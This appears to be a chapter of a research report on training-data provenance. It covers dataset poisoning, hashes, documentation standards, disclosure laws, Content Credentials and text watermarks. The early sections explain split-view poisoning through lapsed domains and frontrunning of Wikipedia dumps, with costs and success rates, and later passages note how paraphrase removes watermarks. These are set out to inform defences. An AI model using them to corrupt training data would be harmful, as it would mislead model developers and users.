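Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storing the content would be too expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the content again, perhaps years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on such lists called split-view poisoning, in which the person training on the list receives different content from what its compiler saw at the same address.

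Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, an attacker can take over the domain and put new content at every address on it without breaking into anything. Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. One of them, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

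The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded these lists. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images. A model trained on the result misclassified the target image in 60% of cases. They also searched for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

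Hashes stop this attack. The compiler publishes the hash H(x) of the original content x, and the user keeps the downloaded content x′ only if

H(x′) = H(x)

The check is also wasteful. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, presumably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. Strict checking would discard 62% of the surviving images to catch very few attacks, if any. LAION-400M's creators made the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

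The user's own software may also cause a failed check. In *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?*, a discussion among Common Crawl users, someone who had repacked some of the crawl's records found that one failed its hash check but still extracted without trouble.

Corpora built from Common Crawl's stored pages avoid split-view poisoning, but the risk returns if a developer downloads the pages again from a list of URLs. A new advertisement is enough to change a web page's hash, so hashing the extracted text makes more sense. Accepting text because it is similar to the original would be unsafe, because a small edit can reverse the meaning. In an article with 600 five-word sequences, replacing "unsafe" with "safe" once leaves a similarity of 595/605, or 98%.

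Even a pipeline that stores everything can misattribute texts from a lapsed domain. If the *Herald* closed and a forger bought its domain, the address field would be correct for both the paper's old articles and the forger's new ones. The capture time would distinguish them only if the record also included the date the domain last changed owners.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site and publishes complete copies, called dumps, instead. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could time an edit to get into a dump, which they call frontrunning. In 2022, the software began copying the English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through them in order of their identification numbers. The time at which it would reach an article was therefore predictable:

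t ≈ t₀ + (s − s₀)

Here t₀ is when the new dump starts, s₀ is when the previous dump started, and s is when the software reached the article in that previous dump. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour. The attacker would insert a false sentence shortly before the predicted time t. Editors might delete it the same afternoon, but it would remain in the dump permanently.

The researchers studied 18 months of Wikipedia's history, without making any edits themselves, and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Combining this with the errors in their timing, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the dump, the figure that Zhang and colleagues later relied on. The estimate assumes that Wikipedia doesn't ban the attacker or limit the rate of edits. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the most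 exposed had an estimated rate of 25.3%.

A hash can only show that two copies are the same, so it offers no protection against false text in the original. The false sentence was already on the page when the software copied it, so the dump's hash will match. Likewise, a copy of the bixonimania preprints can match the originals to the last byte even though the disease doesn't exist.

Random order would help. If a dump takes 24 hours and editors remove a bad edit after 2.5 hours, the average in English, the chance that the software copies the article during that time is about

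2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%

Another option is for Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, to copy an article, wait a day, and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. By the researchers' figures, editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce the share that survives from 50% to 10%. Neither defence works against a subtle falsehood that no editor notices, and both are weaker in languages with few editors.

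A developer could get much the same protection without Wikimedia's help by keeping each article's revision number. An export of the *Main Page* of Debian Wiki, which uses the same software as Wikipedia, includes the revision's number, the previous revision's number, the time, the user's name and a hash of the text. Months later, just before training, a program could look up what happened to each revision and replace those that editors had undone. Undoing an edit usually restores the earlier text exactly, so the program could detect it by checking whether an earlier hash reappears.

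### What has changed since 2023

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

In May 2025, the American agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and foreign partners published guidance titled *AI Data Security*. It warns of both attacks and recommends hashes and secure provenance tracking, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

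A month earlier, Common Crawl (2025) had announced that it planned to put hashes of its data on a blockchain later that year. A blockchain is a public ledger designed so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. Developers could use the hashes to check that their copy of a crawl matches the one Common Crawl made, but not to check whether the pages in it are genuine.

Wikimedia has also changed its dumps, though apparently for other reasons. Its download page marks the old dumps as deprecated and offers a newer export, and according to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker, the twice-monthly schedule for some files has changed. The plan for the new system, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, lists guaranteed service levels as a benefit. An attacker would have to work out the new timing, but it may still be predictable.

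Hashes also help only if the published ones are complete. In September 2025, users on Wikimedia Phabricator reported that one file of hashes for the English Wikipedia dump was 476 bytes, down from 124 kilobytes the month before. Anyone checking that dump probably had no hash for most of its files.

### Standards for describing datasets

Most documentation schemes describe whole datasets, so they leave out much of what the sample record contains. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018, lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer in prose: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, records similar facts in a form that software can read, including the licence, the files and the meaning of each column. The Data & Trust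 Alliance, a group of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards the same year for firms that exchange data. The standards cover a dataset's source, history and permitted uses.

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is more flexible because it can describe anything from a corpus to a sentence. It has three basic categories: entities, such as texts; activities, such as copying or translating; and agents, such as people, companies or programs. Standard relations connect these, such as one text being derived from another. Another relation, "acted on behalf of", records the kind of link that a launderer hides. A PROV record could state that the "Clean Water Forum" acted on behalf of the water company, but somebody would have to discover this and enter it.

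The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checks existing dataset documentation. In 2023, it audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mainly for finetuning. It found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates were above 50%. These figures suggest that any field dataset creators fill in themselves may be unreliable.

| Scheme | Level | What it records | Could it reveal who paid for the forum's paper? |
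|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Dataset | Creators' answers about purpose, contents, collection and upkeep | Only if the creators knew |
| Croissant | Dataset, files and columns | Licence, creators, file details, structure | No |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Dataset | Source, history, permitted uses | Only if the supplier disclosed it |
| PROV | Any, down to a passage | Derivations, activities, responsible agents | Yes, once someone has entered it |
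| Data Provenance Initiative audits | Dataset, later also website | Licences, creators, sources, restrictions on crawling | No: the audits concern permission |

A developer could combine the schemes, using Croissant to describe the columns that hold each document's record and PROV's vocabulary for the column that lists changes. That would cover the chain of custody from the crawler onwards.

Another of the Initiative's audits, from 2024, covered 14,000 web domains and found that, within a year, more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web corpus, had become fully off limits to AI crawlers. These restrictions probably make forgeries a larger share of the text that crawlers can still collect, because a propaganda site that publishes a sitemap for crawlers has no reason to block them.

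### The Common Pile: choosing sources by their papers

Kandpal and colleagues accepted only sources with documented rights for the Common Pile, released in June 2025. They collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books and computer code. By comparison, FineWeb, a general web corpus, has 44 terabytes, according to Hohensinner and colleagues.

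Web pages needed the most checking. The developers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages marked with an open licence. Many of these markers applied only to a single picture on the page, so people checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where the licence covered everything. For YouTube, the developers chose more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos. They also left out text generated by language models, because nobody has settled whether its makers may license it freely. For finetuning datasets, they relied on the Data Provenance Initiative's records.

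Kandpal and colleagues tested the corpus by training two models of 7 billion parameters, called Comma. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as Llama 1, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on code and academic knowledge but weaker on two tests of common sense, perhaps because hobby sites and personal blogs are rare in the corpus. The model trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2, although the developers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests.

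A more controlled comparison used smaller models, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The Common Pile beat three other openly licensed corpora on every test, but FineWeb did better than it on most. Choosing sources by their documentation therefore lowers quality somewhat and greatly reduces the amount of data available. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the size of the effect on a leading model is still unknown.

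Selecting texts by open licence also gives limited protection against forgery, because a licence is evidence of permission to use a text, not of its accuracy. Patents are one of the corpus's largest sources, and an authentic patent can describe a machine that doesn't work. The corpus also includes openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, so the *Cureus* article on bixonimania would qualify if it carried an open licence.

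Licence checks may even favour launderers. The *Herald* depends on subscriptions and reserves its rights, so a corpus like this would exclude it. The "Clean Water Forum" wants as many readers as possible and would gladly mark its paper as free to reuse, and a person who checked that licence would find it valid.

Manual review of sources helps. A reviewer approving 1,000 domains or 2,000 channels could check who runs each one while checking its licence. Kandpal and colleagues checked only rights, but the procedure would be the same.

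### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but not this rule, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

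The form that providers fill in is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It asks for different amounts of detail depending on how the provider obtained the data:

| Data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets, including Common Crawl snapshots | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
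| Pages the provider crawled itself | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| The same, for small and medium-sized companies | The top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | That such licences exist, and the type of data |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already public, otherwise a general description |
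| Text generated by AI models | Which models produced it |

The categories are broad. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type. Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's final mixture is far smaller, so a provider with similar proportions would probably not have to name it. The form offers three ranges for the total amount of text, and models trained on 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens fall into the same one. The mandatory sections don't cover documents that a chatbot looks up when answering a question.

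California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted, purchased or AI-generated material. The law doesn't require a list of websites.

Companies were slow to comply with the European rule. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries and one similar document, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

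They graded these documents on 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss public project, did best, with 93% for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33%. Its entry on public data reads, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a high grade is not evidence that the sources are sound.

When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, though the lab's researchers had found some of them only by accident. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now counts 80 summaries and reports vague and incomplete answers. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers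 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Would a summary reveal a laundered source?

In most cases, the summary would not show that a corpus contains pages from the Pravda network, whatever share of the text they make up. A provider that used Common Crawl's snapshots only has to name the snapshots, and the summary will list none of the websites in them.

A provider that runs its own crawler has to reveal more. On the form, it must list the top 10% of domains by amount of text scraped, without their subdomains. The many Pravda sites that share one central domain would therefore count together, which makes the network more likely to be on the list, where a journalist could search for it. But if a provider had scraped 20 million domains, the list would contain two million names and leave out the 18 million with the least text, probably including a forum that published a single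 paper.

Even a complete list would show the "Clean Water Forum", the trade magazine and the local blog as three unrelated sites. It would show texts about bixonimania only under the name of PubMed Central or a preprint server, which are real and mostly reliable. To trace such texts to their origin, an outsider would need document-level records, especially the links between near-copies, and often evidence about money that no pipeline collects.

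The summary was designed mainly for other purposes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* emphasises what copyright holders can learn from it, and the law is also meant to protect trade secrets. Providers have a legitimate argument against publishing a full list of sources, since it would help competitors. Such a list could also show forgers which of their sites had passed the filters.

Letting people ask providers about one site at a time would avoid much of this problem. The European Commission already recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected works from a particular domain, though this is voluntary. If the recommendation also covered accredited researchers, a researcher who had just exposed a fake institute could ask each provider how many of the institute's pages were in the corpus and whether they had been removed.

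## What do Content Credentials and watermarks prove about a text?

A pipeline's records begin when a crawler fetches a page, so they can't show who wrote the text or what happened to it earlier. Two tools add information before that point. A publisher can sign a text with a Content Credential before releasing it, which can help establish that the text is authentic. The software that runs a language model can leave a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, but this indicates only that a particular model was probably involved.

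### What a credential contains

A Content Credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that calls the record a manifest in its technical documents. The latest version of the standard, 2.5, is dated 9 October 2026.

Suppose the *Tarnmouth Herald* signs its story about lead in the water on 3 March. Its publishing software builds the credential in five steps:

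1. It writes assertions, which are single statements about the article. C2PA requires every standard credential to include one about actions, such as creating or editing the text.
2. It computes a hash of the article and stores this in a further assertion, which binds the credential to that exact text.
3. It collects the hashes of all the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with the *Herald*'s private key and adds a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms whose key it is.
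5. It has a time-stamping service countersign the record with the current time.

A reader's software then makes three checks:

H(text received) = hash in the assertion

H(assertion) = hash in the claim

Verify(claim, signature, *Herald*'s public key) = true

If someone changes "nine" to "ninety" in the article, the first check fails. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, the second check fails. If the forger then adjusts the claim to match, the third check fails, because a new signature requires the *Herald*'s private key. Finally, the software checks whether the authority behind the certificate is on a trust list. Without this step, the imitation *Herald* could issue itself a certificate in the real newspaper's name.

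When the editors add their correction on 5 March, the software adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, so the history shows both versions. Such a history can have gaps, since people may edit a file with software that doesn't update the record (C2PA, 2025).

C2PA calls a time stamp "proof of existence", meaning that the signed text existed by that time. This would help against backdated pages, because a page made in 2026 can't have a trusted stamp from 2019. But the security researcher David Buchanan has found a way around this for media files. The standard lets a signer exclude part of a file from the hash, and the signer can change that part after the stamp without causing an error. The text methods need exclusions too, because a credential inside a text can't be part of the text's own hash. A careful verifier would check that only the credential is excluded.

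Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a valid result means only that the assertions are well formed, belong to the content and have not changed since someone signed them. The specification does not cover whether the recorded information is good or bad. The water company could sign its press release containing the false lead reading, and every check would pass.

In March 2024, the BBC's verification team launched a feature that used Content Credentials to show how it had checked its material. One of the featured videos, about gang violence in Haiti, had a recycled recording of gunfire dubbed over it. The BBC published a correction and muted the passage. The video did come from the BBC, but the credential could not show that the sound was false.

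### Three ways to attach a credential to text

Unlike a photo file, plain text has no separate place for metadata. C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3, in January 2026. Version 2.4 followed in April with three methods for text, all still in use. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* documents free software for them. Encypher says it wrote the standard's text specification, and it sells signing services.

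| Method | Where the credential goes | Typical files | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | At the end of the text | Plain text, passages that people copy and paste | The visible text, after normalisation |
| Marked block | In a comment or the file's opening settings | Program code, Markdown, XML | The file's exact bytes, apart from the block |
| HTML element | In the page's head, either complete or as a link | Web pages | The page's code, apart from any credential inside it |

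The invisible characters are variation selectors. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters in computer text, has two ranges of them, and they normally choose between versions of the symbol before them. The ranges contain 16 and 240 selectors:

16 + 240 = 256

A byte also has 256 possible values, so the software can replace each byte of the manifest with one selector. Readers can't see the selectors, and anyone who copies the whole text also copies the credential. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another library, the specification recommends this method only where no other is feasible.

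A marked block is visible to anyone who opens the file. It sits between a line announcing a C2PA manifest and a closing line, and contains either the manifest or its address. *c2pa-structured-text* lists the form the block takes in each file type. In JavaScript, for example, it follows the two slashes that begin a comment.

A web page's publisher can put the whole manifest in the page's code or link to a copy elsewhere. Encypher's documentation marks the link as preferred.

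### The *Herald*'s signed article in a pipeline

The *Herald* would normally use the HTML method. If the manifest is in the page's code, the crawler's WARC file contains both the credential and the exact bytes that the hash covers, so a developer can still check the signature years later. Linking to the manifest suits publishers best but is riskier for an archive, because the crawler saves only the link and somebody must download the manifest separately before the *Herald* closes or reorganises its site.

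The hash covers the whole page, including menus and advertisements. A server that inserts a different advertisement for each visitor would have to sign the page again each time, or the check would fail on a genuine article.

Text extraction then removes the credential, because extractors discard the page's head and scripts. Keeping the manifest would not help much, since its hash was computed from the page's code and cannot match the extracted text. Extraction also removes a marked block in a web page's HTML comments. In a corpus of program code, the block might survive as an ordinary comment, but even converting the line endings would stop its hash from matching.

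Invisible characters are more likely to survive extraction if the *Herald* puts them in the body of the article. But the visible text must also stay the same to match the credential, and extraction and cleaning often drop a caption or footer or join two lines. After any such change, a verifier can still read the *Herald*'s name in the credential but reports that the text doesn't match.

The next hazard is Unicode normalisation. Unicode can store the same visible text in more than one way. For example, "ó" can be one character or an "o" followed by a separate accent. The common normal form, NFC, combines them. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the signing software converts the visible text to NFC before it computes the hash, so later conversion to NFC doesn't change the hash. A stricter form, NFKC, replaces "m²" with "m2" and the single character "…" with three full stops, and either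 change alters the hash.

The size of the credential creates a further problem. Suppose the article has 3,000 visible characters and the manifest has 5,000 bytes. The invisible characters then make up

5,000 / (3,000 + 5,000) = 62.5%

of the document, and a filter for odd symbols might reject the whole article because the *Herald* had signed it. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text, each selector takes up three or four bytes, so the credential grows to almost 20,000 bytes. A tokeniser that splits unfamiliar characters into single bytes could turn it into nearly 20,000 tokens, compared with perhaps 700 for the article itself. Any developer who noticed this would delete the selectors.

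Deduplication could damage whatever is left. All the *Herald*'s manifests may contain the same certificate, which the software would encode as the same long run of selectors. A pipeline that deletes long repeated passages, as Olmo 3's does, could cut the certificate out of most articles. It might also keep an aggregator's unsigned copy instead of the signed original.

A developer can avoid most of these losses by checking the credential before extraction and saving the result in the document's record: who signed, when, under which authority, and whether the hashes matched. The developer can then discard the credential. During deduplication, the pipeline could keep the signed copy, or at least attach the result to whichever copy it keeps. The developer could also use the verified name as a source label in training.

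A rule that always favours signed copies would be easy to exploit. Anyone can copy a text, remove its credential if it has one, and sign it themselves. The International Burke Institute could have signed the articles it copied from real scholars. Its signature would have been valid, and the pipeline would have discarded the unsigned originals. An earlier time stamp on the original would expose the theft, but only if the original publisher had signed it.

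The standard now supports WARC files and Parquet, a table format that many datasets use. Common Crawl could therefore sign its archives, but a signature, like its planned hashes, would authenticate only the copy of the crawl, not the pages in it.

### Who signs text, and who checks?

There seems to be no public evidence that any developer's training pipeline reads Content Credentials. None of the filters that Olmo 3's developers describe does so.

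Figures on how many text publishers sign their articles are also lacking. C2PA reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, but an organisation can support the standard without signing any articles. The news organisations known to sign their content are mostly broadcasters, such as France Télévisions. Quinn (2025), in a presentation for the news-industry standards body IPTC, describes a list of verified news publishers and a plugin for signing content in the website software WordPress. The plugin was not yet public at the time.

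Companies often remove credentials from files that pass through their services. When journalists uploaded a video with a credential to eight social media platforms in October 2025, none of the platforms kept the credential. Credentials on text are unlikely to survive copying from site to site any better, since each site usually puts the text in a new page.

While so few publishers sign, a missing credential is almost no evidence of forgery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer thinks it 60% likely that an article is really from the *Herald*, that the *Herald* signs 1% of its articles, and that forgers never have a valid signature in its name. For an unsigned article, the probability becomes

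0.6 × 0.99 / (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4) ≈ 0.598

so it hardly changes. If the *Herald* signed 95% of its articles, the same calculation would give

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4) ≈ 0.07

and the missing signature would be strong evidence of a fake. This works only for pages as the publisher served them. An aggregator's copy may be unsigned simply because the aggregator's software dropped the credential.

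A valid signature in the *Herald*'s name would be much stronger evidence, although a thief could have signed with a stolen key. An authority can revoke a certificate after a theft, but critics of the standard have pointed out that its rules did not always require verifiers to check for revocation. A developer who verifies old pages should check whether and when the certificate was revoked.

### How a watermark gets into the words

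A watermark needs no metadata and no extra characters. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, and a random number normally decides between them. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words influence the choice.

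Suppose the model is completing the sentence "The lead readings at two sites were" and gives "high" and "elevated" a probability of 50% each. A simplified version of SynthID-Text works as follows:

1. The software combines the key, the preceding words and each candidate, and computes a 0 or a 1 for each candidate.
2. It draws two words at random according to the model's probabilities. Both draws may give the same word.
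3. The word with the higher number wins. If the numbers are equal, chance decides.

If "elevated" has a 1 and "high" has a 0, "high" wins only when both draws produce it, so "elevated" wins 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. After different words, the numbers may be reversed, so the watermark doesn't make "elevated" more common overall, which is why readers don't notice it. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference between the ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

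For any set of candidates, the chance that the winner has a 1 is

P = 1/2 + 1/4 × (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for word i. With two equally likely words, P is 0.625. In text without this watermark, it is 0.5. To detect the watermark, someone with the key recomputes the number for every word and counts the 1s. The table shows what to expect.

| Passage | 1s expected with the watermark | 1s expected without it | Chance that unmarked text scores at least as high |
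|---|---|---|---|
| 20 even choices between two words | 12.5 | 10 | 13% (for 13 or more) |
| 200 even choices | 125 | 100 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 200 choices where one word has a probability of 95% | About 105 | 100 | 26% |
| 200 words by a person, 10 of them replaced by the model in even choices | About 101 | 100 | 47% |

The real method runs many such rounds for each word, so it needs less text, but it has the same weaknesses. Short passages contain too few choices. In factual passages, one word is often clearly right, and when its probability reaches 100%, the formula gives exactly 0.5. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. In this simplified version, if one word had a 95% probability at every choice, a passage would need about 5,500 words to give as clear a signal as 200 even choices. Program code also contains less of the watermark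 than ordinary prose.

For anyone looking for forgeries, the most important parts of a fake news report are its names, figures and quotations. A model that copies these from its instructions has almost no choice about which words to use, so the watermark is mainly in the connecting prose.

A watermark survives much of what destroys a credential, because extraction and normalisation leave most of the words in place and a detector can work on an excerpt. Paraphrase and translation remove it. Each word's number also depends on the words before it, so changing one word disturbs the numbers of the next few. If the software uses four preceding words, replacing every fifth word would disturb all the numbers. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

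### Europe's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in Europe to mark its output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market have a transition period. A code of practice sets out how to comply, and Anthropic says it was one of about 190 organisations to sign the code in July.

According to Search Engine Journal, the code generally requires two separate marks on images, audio, video and text in files. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if the passage is longer than 200 tokens. The code's drafters expect to lower this limit as methods improve. Most social media posts are shorter than the current limit, including many like those the Burke Institute's operators wrote with ChatGPT.

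The duty to mark output also has exceptions for ordinary editing, including grammar correction, spellchecking and translation, according to guidelines the European Commission issued on 20 July. Publishers have a separate duty to tell readers about some AI-written text. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that a wholly AI-written article needs no visible label if a named person takes responsibility for it. The invented reporter on the imitation *Herald* would not satisfy the law, but a crawler can't tell an invented name from a real one.

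Anthropic marks more than the rules require. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe, and it also marks translations. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 12 August that marking had begun, but Anthropic referred to future models in its explanation two days later. The current *How Claude marks AI-generated content* covers models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Files such as PNG and JPEG images get a Content Credential instead of the watermark.

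For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Text generated before Anthropic added the watermark doesn't have it.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns press offices that a release written by people could carry Claude's watermark if they use Claude to tidy, translate or format it. Stan describes the watermark as marking even a corrected comma. According to Anthropic's more precise account, Claude reproduces nearly all the original words when it proofreads a text, and its few corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. In a translation, however, Claude chooses every word, so the watermark would be clear even if a person wrote the original and checked the result.

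Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credential with a free tool, but access to the watermark detector is limited. Anthropic offers it to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some companies can also use it to check their own Claude output. Another AI developer wanting to screen a training corpus does not clearly belong to any of these groups. One reason to limit access is that forgers could otherwise edit a text until the detector no longer found anything. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

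Microsoft (2026) describes a layered system for its Office programs and Copilot, in a page last updated on 1 December.

| Marker | Where Microsoft uses it | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credential | Files that Copilot creates and nobody has altered | Editing, because the standard doesn't yet support Office editing and co-authoring |
| Office provenance marker, an identifier stored inside the file | Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that someone creates or edits with AI features | Converting the file, or saving it in a program that drops the metadata |
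| Text watermark | Text that an AI model generates, in chats and in documents | Rewriting |

While a document stays in Office, the provenance marker remains even if a person's edits remove the Content Credential. In a training pipeline, only the watermark has much chance of surviving, because extracting the text from a Word file removes both kinds of metadata. Losing the Office marker matters little for finding forgeries, because it indicates that AI played some part in the file, but not which passages AI wrote or how much.

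### What the tools can show about a forgery

A watermark is evidence of how a text was produced, but it doesn't distinguish honest writers from dishonest ones, because both use the same models. Content Credentials identify who vouched for a text, which helps only readers who already know whether to trust the signer. Neither method shows whether the text's claims, such as reported lead readings, are correct.

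| Text | Likely credential | Likely watermark | What the text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Herald*'s article, translated by Claude | The *Herald*'s, if it signs | Yes | Honest |
| The imitation *Herald*'s interview, written by a person | None, or one in the imitator's own name | No | Fabricated |
| The "Clean Water Forum" paper, written by the agency's staff | The forum's own, fully valid | No | Laundered |
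| RT's article on biological laboratories | RT's own, if it signs | No | Authentic but false |
| A village history site | None | No | Honest |

A developer who discarded watermarked text would remove only the *Herald*'s translated article from this list, while accepting only signed text would remove the village history and keep the forum's paper. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) raises a related objection to a simple "AI was used" label. People writing in a second language and some people with disabilities rely on AI tools, and the label puts their work in the same category as a propagandist's.

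Watermark detection would have missed most of the forgeries described earlier. Most of the Burke Institute articles that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work. The Pravda network's machine translations would carry a mark if they came from a watermarked model, but so would a respectable news agency's translations. Forgers can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no one requires them to turn on a watermark.

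Watermarks could be more useful against sites that mass-produce AI-written text, as the Hanover Institute did, if they use a commercial model. Even if each page is too short for a reliable result, a detector can pool the pages of one site. With 100 pages of 20 even choices each, the simplified watermark would produce about 1,250 1s, against 1,000 in unmarked text. The standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation, is

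√2,000 / 2 ≈ 22

so the difference would be about eleven times that. A site that presents itself as a team of human scholars, but whose essays all carry the watermark, deserves a closer look. The finding would not prove that the essays are false, but it would contradict what the site says about itself.

Screening a whole crawl requires a strict threshold. The United Nations University (UNU) explains that false alarms are rarer than one might expect, because a person would have to reproduce a specific statistical pattern by accident, and merely writing like a chatbot isn't enough. But a false-alarm rate of 1 in 4,000 would still flag about 535,000 of 2.14 billion unmarked pages. A rate of one in a billion would flag about two, but a marked page would then need about 580 even choices to have a 50% chance of detection. The developer would also need a detector from every company that marks text,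 since each uses its own key.

Credentials are the better tool against impersonation. A forged interview under the *Herald*'s name is much easier to catch if the newspaper signs all its articles and says so publicly. To check an article, the developer then needs only the *Herald*'s certificate and the original page. Laundering is harder to catch, because each intermediary can truthfully sign what it published. A chain of credentials would lead back to the water company only if everyone in the chain preserved it, and the agency that wrote the paper had strong reasons not to.

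### The privacy objection

A system that records where a text came from can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. In a hypothetical case from a report by the human rights group WITNESS, quoted by Techdirt, a documentary filmmaker's distributors require editing software with Content Credentials. By default, the software attaches the user's account details to every exported file, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu. The filmmaker captures a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file includes the filmmaker's name.

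The example is a video, but a leaked memo could expose its source in the same way if the word processor signed it with the user's name. WITNESS also warns that credentials can build up into a detailed profile of one person's work, and that checking a credential can leave a record of who looked at the content. Without any change to the standard, a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work could carry a recognised credential.

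C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) makes adoption optional and provides for redacting assertions. C2PA's principles also give creators control over what a credential includes, and the name in WITNESS's example came from a separate identity extension. These are good answers for an informed user who can choose the software. But the distributors chose it for the filmmaker in the example, who did not know there was anything to redact. C2PA's own study of possible harms acknowledges that people could lose control of personal information and that free speech could suffer.

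Claude's watermark doesn't raise this problem in the same form because, according to Anthropic, neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI and doesn't oppose marking itself. According to Techdirt, it apparently took part in drafting the EU's code.

For training data, a signature from the publisher is usually enough. The *Herald* can vouch for an article without revealing its source or even its reporter, and a pipeline can save the newspaper's name and delete personal details in the credential. Anonymous writers have no newspaper to sign for them, and recognised certificates cost money. If developers gave less weight to every unsigned text, they would mostly penalise people who can't afford a certificate or can't safely use one.

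## Can a model's claim be traced back to the documents behind it?

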